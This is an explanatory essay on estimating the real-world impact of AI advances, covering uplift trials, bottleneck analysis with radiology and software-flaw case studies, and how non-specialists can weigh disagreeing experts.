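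METR (2025) worried that readers would take the slowdown to mean that AI tools were not useful in general, a conclusion that Becker and colleagues explicitly reject. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a later reanalysis, estimates what repeated trials might find if their results varied as much as those of medical and economic trials usually do. Even with no improvement in AI, the results could range from tasks taking 55% less time to tasks taking nearly three times as long. A trial of sixteen people can show that a slowdown happens in one setting, but not how common slowdowns are.

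The trial also could not measure the effect of long practice. Only 44% of the developers had previously used Cursor, the main AI tool in the study. The programmer Simon Willison published a reply from a member of the study's team, who accepted that some skills might appear only after hundreds of hours of use. But such practice can also make people worse at working without AI, which would make the tool look better by comparison.

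### METR's later measurements

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The returning developers' result is a striking change from the first trial, but both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data a poor guide to the true effect.

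By then, many developers did not want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, probably partly because pay had been cut to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and METR thinks its estimates of the time saved are probably too low. For example, if developers held back three of every ten equally long tasks, and AI would have cut the time for those three by 80%, a measured saving of 4% would correspond to a true saving of about 27%.

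Even willing volunteers may no longer provide a fair comparison between working with and without AI. *Cyborg evals*, an essay on testing people together with AI, argues that programmers used to these tools are now slower without them than programmers were before the tools existed. Its example is a job that took eight hours in 2024 and now takes 20 without AI. If people with AI finish it in four, they are twice as fast as programmers were in 2024 and five times as fast as programmers without AI are now. A firm deciding whether to keep its AI subscription should use the fivefold figure, because its staff would now take 20 hours without the tool, but the twofold figure is the better measure of how much AI has sped up the field since 2024.

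*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a method that doesn't require finding unaided workers. Researchers would estimate how long each of 50 tasks would have taken an engineer in 2022, then time people doing those tasks with each new model. This would cost about $10,000 per model, but the results would depend on how good the original estimates were.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned each participant to work with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight working hours to speed up a program that gives an AI model extra training. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

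That figure compares two models, so it does not measure the gain over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 already doubled people's speed on this task, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast as unaided workers. The pilot also used a single task with a clear score, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models are strong at this kind of optimisation. The pilot is good evidence that newer models can help people more than older ones, but a weak basis for estimating the gain across a researcher's whole job.

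METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent thought AI had made their work three times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change.

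Respondents estimated that their gain in value rose from 1.3 times in March 2025 to 2 times a year later. If they exaggerated both figures by a similar factor, the rise could be real even though both are too high. The survey, the second trial and the reluctance to work without AI make it likely that AI was speeding up many programmers by early 2026, though nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

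### Biology with newer models

The newer evidence in biology comes mainly from written tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices questions from eight benchmarks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without (interval 2.6 to 6.9). The novices with AI still did worse than the models alone, so the novices limited the result even though the tests involved no laboratory work.

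Anthropic has tested trained biologists on writing plans for dangerous scenarios. In a test of its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview with 33 people, those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. Assessors judged none of the plans fully workable.

These gains are clearer than the ones Hong and colleagues found, but they come from tests that don't include hands-on work. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models, or one with experienced biologists. Trained people might gain more from the same model because they can recognise wrong answers and ask better follow-up questions, or less because they already know much of the information it provides. The evidence on knowledge and planning has therefore changed, but the best evidence on laboratory work is more than a year old.

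### When the work itself changes

Most trials fix the task in advance so that both groups do the same thing. That makes the comparison fair but leaves out the benefit of doing different work. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and code. A document takes one hour with or without AI, while a piece of code takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. METR assumes the day's value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pieces of code, so the engineer does best by spending half the day on each.

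Without AI, the engineer averages four documents and 0.8 pieces of code in an eight-hour day. With AI, the same work takes 4.8 hours, so the engineer is 1.67 times as fast. But the engineer can now produce four documents and four pieces of code in a full day, which would have taken 24 hours without AI. Measured on this new mix of work, the engineer is three times as fast. The value of a day's work rises by a factor of 2.24.

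A trial that uses people's old tasks gives the 1.67. Asking people how long their current work would have taken without AI gives the 3, which includes code that was not worth writing when it took five hours. If people divide their time sensibly, the gain in value lies between the two. The gap widens as one task gets much faster and the others don't, so two careful studies of the same tool can report very different gains.

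Rearranging a whole team's work can make a bigger difference. In the South Korean motor factory, for example, a trial that timed only the soldering would have found that the robot made it slower and missed the gain from freeing the operator for other jobs.

A trial can also overstate the benefit if it measures an early step in the work instead of the final result. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) summarises a study by the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang. Developers who used AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but they completed only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases than developers who did not. More releases reached popular app stores, but downloads and reviews did not increase to match. An experiment that counted code would have shown several times the gain of one that counted releases, and neither would have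 measured demand for the software.

The article does not describe random assignment, and developers who adopt AI may be more active anyway. That could inflate all three figures, but it is less likely to explain why the gain shrinks at each later stage. The researchers attribute the shrinking gain to the steps that people still carry out.

### Null results and positive results

When a trial finds no significant difference, an outsider should look at the interval before concluding that the tool does nothing. Given Hong and colleagues' pooled interval, the models of mid-2025 are unlikely to have multiplied novices' success at a typical task by more than about 2.6. A college deciding whether to buy AI subscriptions for its teaching laboratory should therefore not expect a transformation, but the
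 result would not reassure a government worried about weapons, because even a doubling in the number of capable people might matter a great deal.

A null result from a trial large enough to detect the effect would be stronger evidence that something other than the model's test performance limits people like the participants. They might be unable to get good answers from the model, or a later step might stop them. The result would not show that the model lacks the knowledge, or that a specialist would get stuck at the same point.

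A positive result shows that people like the participants can use the ability to do that task better or faster. To estimate the effect on a whole project, an outsider also needs to know what share of the total time the task takes and whether finishing it sooner would let the project finish sooner. If people become 1.8 times as fast at a task that takes a fifth of a project's time, the project becomes only about 1.10 times as fast.

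Null results also go out of date faster than positive ones. If a 2025 model made no difference to people's work on a task, a better model may still get them past the step where they were stuck, whereas if the 2025 model helped, a better one will probably help too, unless its developer has restricted it or the work has changed. An outsider reading an old trial should therefore check which model the participants used before looking at the result.

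## How can an outsider find a field's bottlenecks?

To turn a trial result into a forecast for a whole field, an outsider has to know what the other steps are and which of them limits the outcome. The procedure below requires no training in the field. Its early parts take little effort and are sometimes enough to answer the question.

1. Name the outcome and the people trying to bring it about.
2. List the steps from the new ability to that outcome.
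3. Estimate each step's share of the time, the cost and the failures.
4. Look for queues, high prices, rationing and repeated complaints.
5. Ask people who do the work what they would wait for next if the improved step were free tomorrow.
6. Find a place where that step was already cheap, and see what happened there.

### Name the outcome and list the steps

The first step is to identify the outcome, because it determines which constraint matters. In *Constraints & Slackness Reasoning Exercises* (2019), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a card game in which a player draws five cards each turn but has only enough energy to play three. If every card is an ordinary attack, energy is the bottleneck. A card that supplies more energy helps, while a card that draws extra cards only adds to those the player lacks the energy to play. But if a single card in the deck wins the game outright,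 the player mostly needs to find it, so drawing more cards becomes the better choice. Wentworth calls a constraint *taut* if it limits the result and *slack* if it doesn't.

It helps to choose an outcome that somebody could count by a certain date. People can argue about every step towards "better cybersecurity", while "fewer hospitals losing access to their records in 2028" points to particular people, such as the hospital staff who install software updates. Regulators, statistical agencies and charities publish figures on the outcomes they track, but it is risky to choose an outcome only because the figures exist. Drug approvals are easier to count than years of healthy life and, as the Fields medallists complained, solved problems are easier to count than mathematical understanding.

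An outsider should list the steps backwards from the outcome, asking each time what had to be in place just before. People who start from the new ability instead tend to stop at the first thing that sounds useful. Review articles describe the main stages, regulators' procedures show who has to approve what, and job descriptions show who does the work. In *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, Langlotz (2025) built such a list for radiology from published research, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and the coding manual of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Such manuals are useful because an insurer has to describe each piece of work it will pay for.

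Official lists, such as a company's process chart, leave out whatever nobody bills for or supervises. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) lists the human limits at each stage of developing new products. Junior staff, for example, may keep an unusual idea to themselves because they expect colleagues to judge them. Trying the idea on an AI system first removes that fear, but if senior staff then choose among the ideas in a meeting, the bottleneck moves from generating ideas to evaluating them. When ideas are easier to generate, evaluators also have more of them to assess, and overloaded evaluators fall back on rules of thumb that disfavor novel ideas.

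### Estimate time, cost and failures

An outsider can find elapsed times in project records, costs in accounts, and failure rates in project registries, where a field has them, as medicine does for clinical trials. An outsider should look at all three because each can suggest a different step as the bottleneck. In drug development, for example, discovery takes about a third of the time, but in the 20% calculation, reducing failures in clinical trials helped more than speeding up discovery.

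Time-use studies, in which researchers follow people around and record what they do, are the best source on working time, but they don't show how long things wait. Suppose a building permit takes 200 days, officials spend two of those days working on the application, and an AI system halves their work. If the application waited because the officials were busy with other applications, they can now handle twice as many, and the queue will shrink. If it waited for a committee that meets twice a year, the applicant gains almost nothing. The officials' work takes up 1% of the time in both cases, so an outsider also has to ask why things wait.

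Rough figures are often enough. If a step takes no more than about 10% of the total time, then by Amdahl's law speeding it up saves at most about 10%, so the outsider can stop investigating unless the advance also improves the quality of the step's output or clears a queue.

### Amodei's list of limits

A list of steps can look complete and still omit whatever makes one of them slow. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei asks how much an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner would speed up different kinds of work, and he gives a checklist of what could limit it. He argues that a field can run short of things that more intelligence doesn't provide, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. The last column below lists questions an outsider might ask about each limit.

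| Limit | Example from Amodei | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a certain time | Which step would take just as long with unlimited expertise? |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too little data to choose between them | Are specialists arguing over something that no existing data could settle? |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems, which even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead | Did faster computers improve predictions here? |
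| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for clinical trials, and people's habits | Who has to agree, and what happens if they refuse? |
| Physical laws | Chips become unreliable when manufacturers pack in too many transistors | How close is current practice to the theoretical limit? |

Amodei leaves out money and ordinary labour, two limits that matter in practice. Cost is part of the reason other children can't get baby KJ's therapy, and intelligence can't make up for a hospital's shortage of staff to run its scanners. An outsider should add both limits to the checklist.

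Some of these limits may be temporary. Amodei expects intelligence to meet many obstacles at first and gradually find ways around them, for instance by developing experiments on cells that replace experiments on animals. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the essay doubts that anyone can rule out faster ways to work within most of these limits, or ways to avoid them. That is a fair objection to treating the list as permanent, but it is less useful for a forecast of the next three years, because somebody would still have to find the way around, test it and persuade others to accept it.

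In the essay, Amodei also suggests how to recognise a field in which intelligence is scarce. He notes that a small number of researchers, often the same people repeatedly, discovered many of the tools behind modern biology, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. If long experiments had been the limit, success should have depended more on luck. Many of the discoveries also came years after they became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Most of the discoveries did not depend on one another, so more researchers could have pursued many at once. Amodei concludes that more talent could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more.

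An outsider can check for these signs in a field's histories and prize citations, but the signs are weaker evidence than they look. The same people may keep succeeding because earlier success brought them money and equipment. A 25-year delay may mean that nobody had the idea, or that the idea was useless until other tools existed. Histories also mostly cover successes, so a reader learns little about equally clever people whose experiments never worked. Amodei has worked as a biologist, which gives his judgement some weight, but he also runs a company that sells artificial intelligence.

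### Queues, prices, rationing and complaints

How people in a field spend their money and time reveals its bottlenecks, and an outsider can observe much of this without understanding the work. In *Coordination as a Scarce Resource*, Wentworth looks at what people earn for easing a constraint. A small company that makes doilies has plenty of potential customers among 300 million Americans, but it struggles to identify and reach them. If people who solve such problems earn a lot, that suggests the problems hold back a lot of business. *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, also by Wentworth, points to industries, such as law, that exist mainly to help non-experts deal with one complicated system.

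Salary surveys, fee schedules and vacancy figures show where prices are high, but this can mislead because a licence or a monopoly can also raise prices. If the law reserves a task for a small profession, its members will be expensive even if a machine could do the work, because the bottleneck is the law rather than the skill. Some bottlenecks have no price. For example, journals seldom pay scientists to review papers, so a shortage of reviewers does not show up in salaries.

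A queue usually forms just before the step that limits the flow, and an outsider can find queues through waiting lists and published processing times. Length alone is a poor measure of the wait, because one office might process a thousand applications in a day while another takes a decade. A better measure is the number waiting divided by the number that leave each month. Some demand doesn't show up in a queue because people have given up joining. For example, a biologist who knows that a rare microscope is booked until next year may design an experiment that doesn't need it.

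People ration things instead of putting a price on them when they think selling them would be unfair or impractical. Committees allocate telescope time and donated organs, and grant agencies publish the share of applications they fund. A low acceptance rate suggests scarcity, although it may also mean that most applications are poor. Looking for things that people leave unused is equally useful. The many known molecules that never became drugs, for example, suggest that drug developers were not mainly short of molecules.

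Complaints are the easiest sign of a bottleneck to collect but the hardest to interpret. Funders sometimes collect them. *Research Bottlenecks to Crop Productivity Workshop Summary* (2026) reports on a 2024 meeting that FFAR, an American funder of agricultural research, held with researchers, companies and other funders. The participants named roots, the interactions between plant hormones, and the energy that plants spend on maintaining themselves as critical but underexplored. Those are gaps in knowledge, which is what researchers notice. Farmers might have named the price of fertiliser. Nearly everyone also complains about money, so a complaint is better evidence of a bottleneck when people at different steps, with different interests, make it independently.

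A bottleneck can lie in how two steps interact, rather than in the busiest step. A software engineer who replied to Wentworth's exercises described two computer systems that send work back and forth. Enlarging one can make the other look like the limit, and enlarging that one can bring the problem back. Wentworth also warns that recognising which constraints limit a field usually requires detailed knowledge of it, which is why the exercises use invented games. An outsider can therefore use queues and prices to make a shortlist of possible bottlenecks, but should then take it to someone who works in the field.

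### Ask the people who do the work

A good question to ask a specialist is "If this step were free and instant from tomorrow, what would you be waiting for next month?" This directs their attention to the next obstacle rather than the general importance of the advance. It also helps to ask when they last had to wait for that thing, and for how long. The answers can still mislead, because most practitioners have never seen the step become free, they know their own part of the process best, and some have a job to protect. An outsider should therefore ask the same question of somebody who works on the following step, who may know that the supposed obstacle is one of several.

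An outsider can look up bottlenecks for many sciences in the *Fundamental Development Gap Map v1.0*, a database covering 20 fields and based on hundreds of conversations with scientists and others. It is published by Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up organisations to build scientific tools. Each entry links a gap to the tools or data that might fill it and to people already working on them. For example, *Limited Understanding of the Chemical Reaction Space* describes chemists' rudimentary knowledge of possible reactions and proposes an open dataset to combine information that is now scattered or behind paywalls. From this entry, an outsider can learn that a shortage of data may limit AI systems that predict chemical reactions, and can then ask whether a new system has overcome that shortage.

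Convergent Research warns that the map is neither comprehensive nor ranked by priority. The map also focuses on gaps that a coordinated team could fill by building a medium-sized piece of infrastructure. In *A mission control for frontier technology*, the organisation describes asking scientists what tool would unblock their whole field. Scientists will answer that question with a tool even if a regulation or a shortage of technicians delays them more. The organisation has raised over $300 million for such projects and wants to raise more. The map is therefore a good place to find technical bottlenecks, but if it doesn't list a legal or social one, that is little evidence that none exists.

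Specialists can also share mistaken beliefs about their field. Convergent Research's *Scientific Roadmapping* says that long conversations with researchers can reveal false but widely held assumptions about which advances are feasible. A roadmap, which sets out the advances a field expects and the order in which they must come, can contain the same false assumptions because specialists write it. If a ten-year-old roadmap named a bottleneck that has since been removed, an outsider can check whether the promised progress followed.

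An outsider may be able to have useful conversations with a field's practitioners without being able to do their work. *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, distinguishes the ability to practise a craft from *interactional expertise*, the ability to talk about it competently with its practitioners. Collins had spent many years among physicists who search for gravitational waves, without doing any of their physics. In one test, a physicist set questions for Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist, and nine researchers in the field compared the written answers. Seven couldn't tell which were Collins's, and two thought he was the physicist.

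The test shows that someone can learn to discuss a field like an insider without working in it, but it involved only one unusually immersed person, so it can't show how easy this is. Collins and Evans argue that people learn to do this through long conversation, and that reading alone is not enough. Someone who reads only the published papers can't tell which ones specialists ignore, or which difficulties are too familiar for anyone to write down. Few outsiders have years to spend on this, but they can consult people who already talk to specialists across a field, such as journalists who cover it and managers of large projects. They can also describe their own list of steps to a practitioner and see what needs correcting. If practitioners at several steps make only small corrections, the list is probably good enough to use. If their corrections conflict, the outsider has to decide whom to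 believe.

### Find a place where the step was already cheap

The last method is to look at what happened when the step became easier in the past, rather than rely on opinion. The step may have become easier through a different technology or in another country, or a rich institution may have been able to afford plenty of it. Examples include Benjamin Jones's case of regressions becoming easy to run and the growth in the number of molecules each chemist could make. Histories of technology and older review articles are good sources, and retired practitioners may remember what people expected at the time.

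These comparisons mislead if the earlier change was smaller or of a different kind, or if something else changed in the same years. If little happened after the earlier change, the reason may also be a bottleneck that has since disappeared. But a past case shows what people did with the extra capacity, which neither a time-use study nor an interview about the future can show.

### Testing the procedure on radiology

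In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). The economist Joshua Gans, who was present, separates this prediction from the advice about training. The advice depends on how many radiologists hospitals will need, so it follows from the prediction only if the rest of the system lets AI that reads images better than radiologists replace them.

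Someone who listed the steps in medical imaging would have found that reading the images is one of several. A doctor orders a scan, a radiologist checks the patient's history and chooses how to take the images, and a technologist runs the scanner. The radiologist then reads the images, writes a report and discusses anything urgent with the doctor.

The share of working time that a task takes can be hard to estimate. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), cites a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, who spent 36% of their time interpreting images. Langlotz averaged what appears to be the same study, which observed 14 Canadian radiologists, with a study of one trainee specialising in brain imaging. The average was 66.7%, but it included time spent performing hands-on procedures as well as interpreting images. Langlotz also tried 80%, in case the two studies over-represented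 teaching hospitals. A Japanese method of planning staff numbers, described in the European *Guidelines and recommendations for radiologist staffing, education and training* (2025), assumes that reporting takes about 60% of radiologists' time.

| Basis of the estimate | Share of radiologists' time | Maximum speedup if that work took no time |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting images, 2012 study | 36% | 1.6 times |
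| Reporting, Japanese assumption | 60% | 2.5 times |
| Interpreting and procedures, Langlotz's average | 67% | 3 times |
| Interpreting and procedures, Langlotz's alternative | 80% | 5 times |

The 36% figure probably understates the share of time a typical radiologist spends reading scans today. A reader of Mousa's article in Works in Progress pointed out that much of the remaining time went on teaching and hands-on procedures, which not all radiologists do. Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026) reports that the share of radiologists who do no such procedures rose from a third in 2008 to half in 2023.

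None of these shares refutes Hinton's advice. If machines had taken over all of this work and the number of scans had stayed the same, hospitals would have needed 36 to 80% fewer hours from radiologists. Reading scans is only part of the job, which explains why some radiologists would remain but not why there are now more of them.

The history of the field would have helped more. Hospitals had replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, which had already sped up much of the reading process. Mousa reports that at Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year, yet nobody lost a job. The typical wait for a report on an emergency patient who had gone home fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors responded by ordering more scans, and imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. That growth would more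 than offset a 27% productivity gain, but it would offset a 98% gain only if CT scans grew faster than the average. Scanners also improved in those years, so the episode is better evidence that faster reading leads to more scans than of how large that effect is.

By 2016 there was also evidence from an earlier attempt to automate the reading of medical images. In 1998 American regulators approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and by 2010 radiologists used it for about 74% of mammograms. Before then, researchers had examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors carried out 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. The software had done well in controlled tests, so this was a warning that such tests might not predict results in clinics.

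If Amodei's list had existed then, an outsider working through it would next have considered constraints from humans. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Mousa adds that regulators demand far more evidence for software that works without a physician, and that many malpractice insurers refuse to cover such software.

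### What happened to radiologists by 2026

The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade, according to an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 positions, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that radiology employment will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. *Crossing the Finish Line*, from the American College of Radiology, cites another official projection, in which the supply of radiologists meets only 90% of demand in 2038. In 2025 Hinton clarified that the prediction had concerned only image analysis.

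Hinton was partly right about image analysis. Mousa describes models that outperform radiologists on standard tests for particular diseases but can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy at a hospital they were not trained on. That evidence predates the models of 2026. The software's task also matters. Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Imaging Technology News (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down because somebody has to check whether each marked abnormality is real.

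Two explanations for the growth in radiology jobs lead to different forecasts. If demand for scans rises whenever they become cheaper, radiologists may stay busy even as the software improves. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* instead emphasises the law. Customers can't legally hire anyone else, and whoever replaced a radiologist would risk a lawsuit. On that view, the software could gain abilities that go unused because of the rules, and a single change in how Medicare pays could bring them into use. The evidence supports both explanations, and nobody has worked out how much each contributed. An outsider should therefore follow the payment rules as closely as the test scores.

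Langlotz estimates that AI could cut the hours radiologists need by 33% within five years, with a range of 14 to 49%. Most of the saving would come from software that drafts reports and from letting AI alone clear scans that are almost certainly normal. Langlotz expects growth in imaging to more than make up for this, but the figures leave that uncertain. The number of scans would have to grow by 49% to offset a 33% cut. The number of CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled over the past decade, which is about 40% in five years. At that rate, total hours would fall slightly. But Langlotz considers the estimated cut an upper limit in practice because few hospitals will adopt every tool. There is also already a shortage of radiologists, so a collapse in jobs within five years looks unlikely, but a modest fall in the demand for their hours is quite possible.

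For patients waiting for a diagnosis, the bottleneck may be a shortage of imaging technologists, the people who operate the scanners. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 of them. If a patient is waiting for a technologist, reading scans faster won't make the scan happen sooner.

This test benefits from hindsight, since we now know which facts to look for. An outsider following the procedure in 2016 could have found good reasons in existing records to doubt that hospitals would soon need fewer radiologists. They couldn't have learned from it how quickly software would improve or how long the rules would stay the same.

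### Applying it to AI that finds software flaws

AI systems now find large numbers of software flaws, but it is too early to know how much this matters. The outcome to judge it by is fewer successful break-ins, which defenders work towards and attackers work against. For defenders, finding a flaw is the first step towards installing a repair. Attackers follow a different series of steps, and finding flaws can come at different points in it.

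*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tries to identify which stages of a cyberattack cost attackers the most. The team divided 13 major attacks since 2010 into seven stages each, from gathering information about the target to carrying out the final aim. Ten security experts at Google estimated how many days and how much money each stage would take a typical Google expert without AI, and a second expert checked each estimate. The team then converted the days into dollars and called any stage that made up at least 10% of the total cost a bottleneck.

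Preparing the tools for the attack was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 cases and took an average of 36% of the resources. Gathering information was a bottleneck in seven and took an average of 19%. An AI system that made preparing the tools free would therefore cut the average cost of an attack by about 36%, so the same budget would pay for roughly 1.6 times as many attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues also tested an AI model at some of these stages. That model is now long outdated, but the cost estimates remain useful because they describe the work without AI.

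Their definition helps show where AI could save attackers money, but it is less informative about attackers who lack a skill altogether. A stage may account for 3% of an expert's costs and still stop a novice completely. All 13 attacks did serious damage or could have, so they also show little about where unsuccessful attackers got stuck. Finding a new flaw can take experts months, but only some attackers need one. Many break-ins start by deceiving an employee instead.

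Recent figures on security flaws show several of the signs described above. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

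If the share of flaws exploited stays at 1.4% while the number of flaws doubles, the number exploited also roughly doubles, to about 1,400 in 2026. If attackers had already had more flaws than they could use, the number exploited should have stayed about the same and the share should have halved. The steady share is therefore weak evidence that a larger supply of flaws helps attackers. But AI may have increased attackers' capacity to use flaws at the same time, attackers may have found some of the flaws before anyone recorded them, or security firms may have become better at noticing exploitation. The figures also count flaws rather than break-ins, and one flaw in widely used software can do more damage than a hundred in little-used software.

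The queue is easier to see for defenders. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its AI found. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

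A defender also needs to know how long the queue would take to clear, which is its length divided by the rate at which items leave it. If maintainers fixed those 217 flaws in one month, they would need almost two years to clear the rest at the same pace. If the fixes took six months, they would need about 11 years. Many of the reports may be recent, some may be duplicates or minor, and maintainers may have made repairs that the ledger doesn't yet show. Even so, such a large gap between reports and fixes suggests that a defender would gain more from help with sorting reports by severity, writing repairs and testing them than from another tool for finding flaws. The ledger doesn't record what happens after a fix, so it can't show whether installing updates is a worse bottleneck than writing them. Maintainers could say what they would wait for next, and some of them have lived through an earlier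 flood of reports, because programs that hunt for flaws automatically have existed for decades.

None of this shows which flaws attackers have, because they keep that secret. A long queue of known but unrepaired flaws is much less dangerous if attackers can't find the same ones or usually get in by other means. Investigations of break-ins would help settle this by showing how often attackers relied on a flaw and how long it had been waiting for repair. The prices that brokers pay for flaws nobody else knows about would also help. If those prices fell sharply as AI tools spread, flaws would be getting easier to obtain, including for buyers who intend to use them.

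## Whose judgement should an outsider trust?

Specialists often disagree about whether an AI advance will matter, partly because each of them knows only some of the answer. AI researchers know what a system can do and how fast such systems improve, while *domain experts*, people trained in the affected field, know what limits that field. Few people know both. When Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, he was a leading expert on neural networks, but that expertise did not cover how Medicare pays for scans. Radiologists knew the payment rules but had little basis for predicting how quickly the software would improve.

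Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, calls a question "hybridized" when a good answer takes evidence or skills from more than one field. One example is what killed the dinosaurs, which geologists, climatologists and others study. Whether an AI advance will matter is also a hybridized question, because it depends on both the AI and the field it affects. Experts who answer it confidently from one field alone are "trespassing", Ballantyne's word for judging matters outside one's competence. Linus Pauling, for example, won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer, which medical studies did not support. Ballantyne doesn't object to experts exploring other fields, only to their holding confident opinions about them. An outsider can therefore work out which half of the question a speaker has studied and treat their views on the other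 half as a layperson's opinion.

### Goldman's five tests

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two disagreeing experts without becoming an expert too. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials and ratings by other experts, their interests and biases, and their track records.

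Novices have trouble judging experts' arguments because these rest largely on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which only experts can check. But novices can watch how the experts respond to each other. If one expert keeps answering the other's evidence and the other doesn't reply, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, since people can practise them. Disputes about AI are easier than most to judge this way, because anybody can look up many of the claims about a field's limits. An outsider can find out whether the law requires a physician to read a scan, or how long drug trials take, and see whether an AI researcher has any reply to such facts. The outsider can also check whether a domain expert's examples of AI failing come from a current model.

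Agreement among experts adds evidence only to the extent that they reached their views independently. Suppose an outsider thinks a bottleneck is equally likely to hold or give way, and that a specialist is twice as likely to predict it will hold when that is true as when it is false. If one specialist predicts it will hold, the outsider's estimate that it will should rise from 50% to 67%. If a second, independent specialist agrees, the estimate should rise to 80%, but if the second merely repeats the first, it should stay at 67%. Goldman shows that agreement from someone who agrees with the first expert only some of the time also adds no evidence if they are just as likely to agree when the first expert is wrong as when the first expert is right.

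In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions does not always hold. One difficulty is that people choose whom to follow. If a careful biologist adopts a colleague's view because that colleague has usually been right, the choice gives an outsider some evidence that the colleague is reliable. Even so, a hundred AI researchers who have all looked at the same chart of test scores provide much less evidence than a hundred independent opinions would. An AI researcher and a hospital manager who reach the same conclusion from different facts may together be more convincing.

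Credentials help an outsider exclude people who know neither AI nor the field it affects. They are less useful for choosing between an AI researcher and a domain expert, because each has good credentials in only one of the two.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of whom to trust, because a claim that only experts can assess today may become obvious to everyone later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see. Forecasts about AI's abilities can be checked quickly because developers publish test scores every few months. Forecasts about outcomes take years to check, and many are too vague to check at all. A person with an excellent record may therefore have earned it entirely by forecasting what AI can do.

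*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to Goldman, argues that a novice who assesses the people testifying will not reliably reach a better-justified judgement. That is a good reason to check claims directly where possible, as the previous section tried to do, and to use the five tests for the rest.

### When biologists predicted AI's abilities

Two surveys about biological risk offer unusually direct evidence of how well specialists judge each half of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported the earlier one in July 2025. The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters*, generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts. Of the experts, 59% said they knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest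 knew one of the two.

The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when the experts were asked to assume that AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

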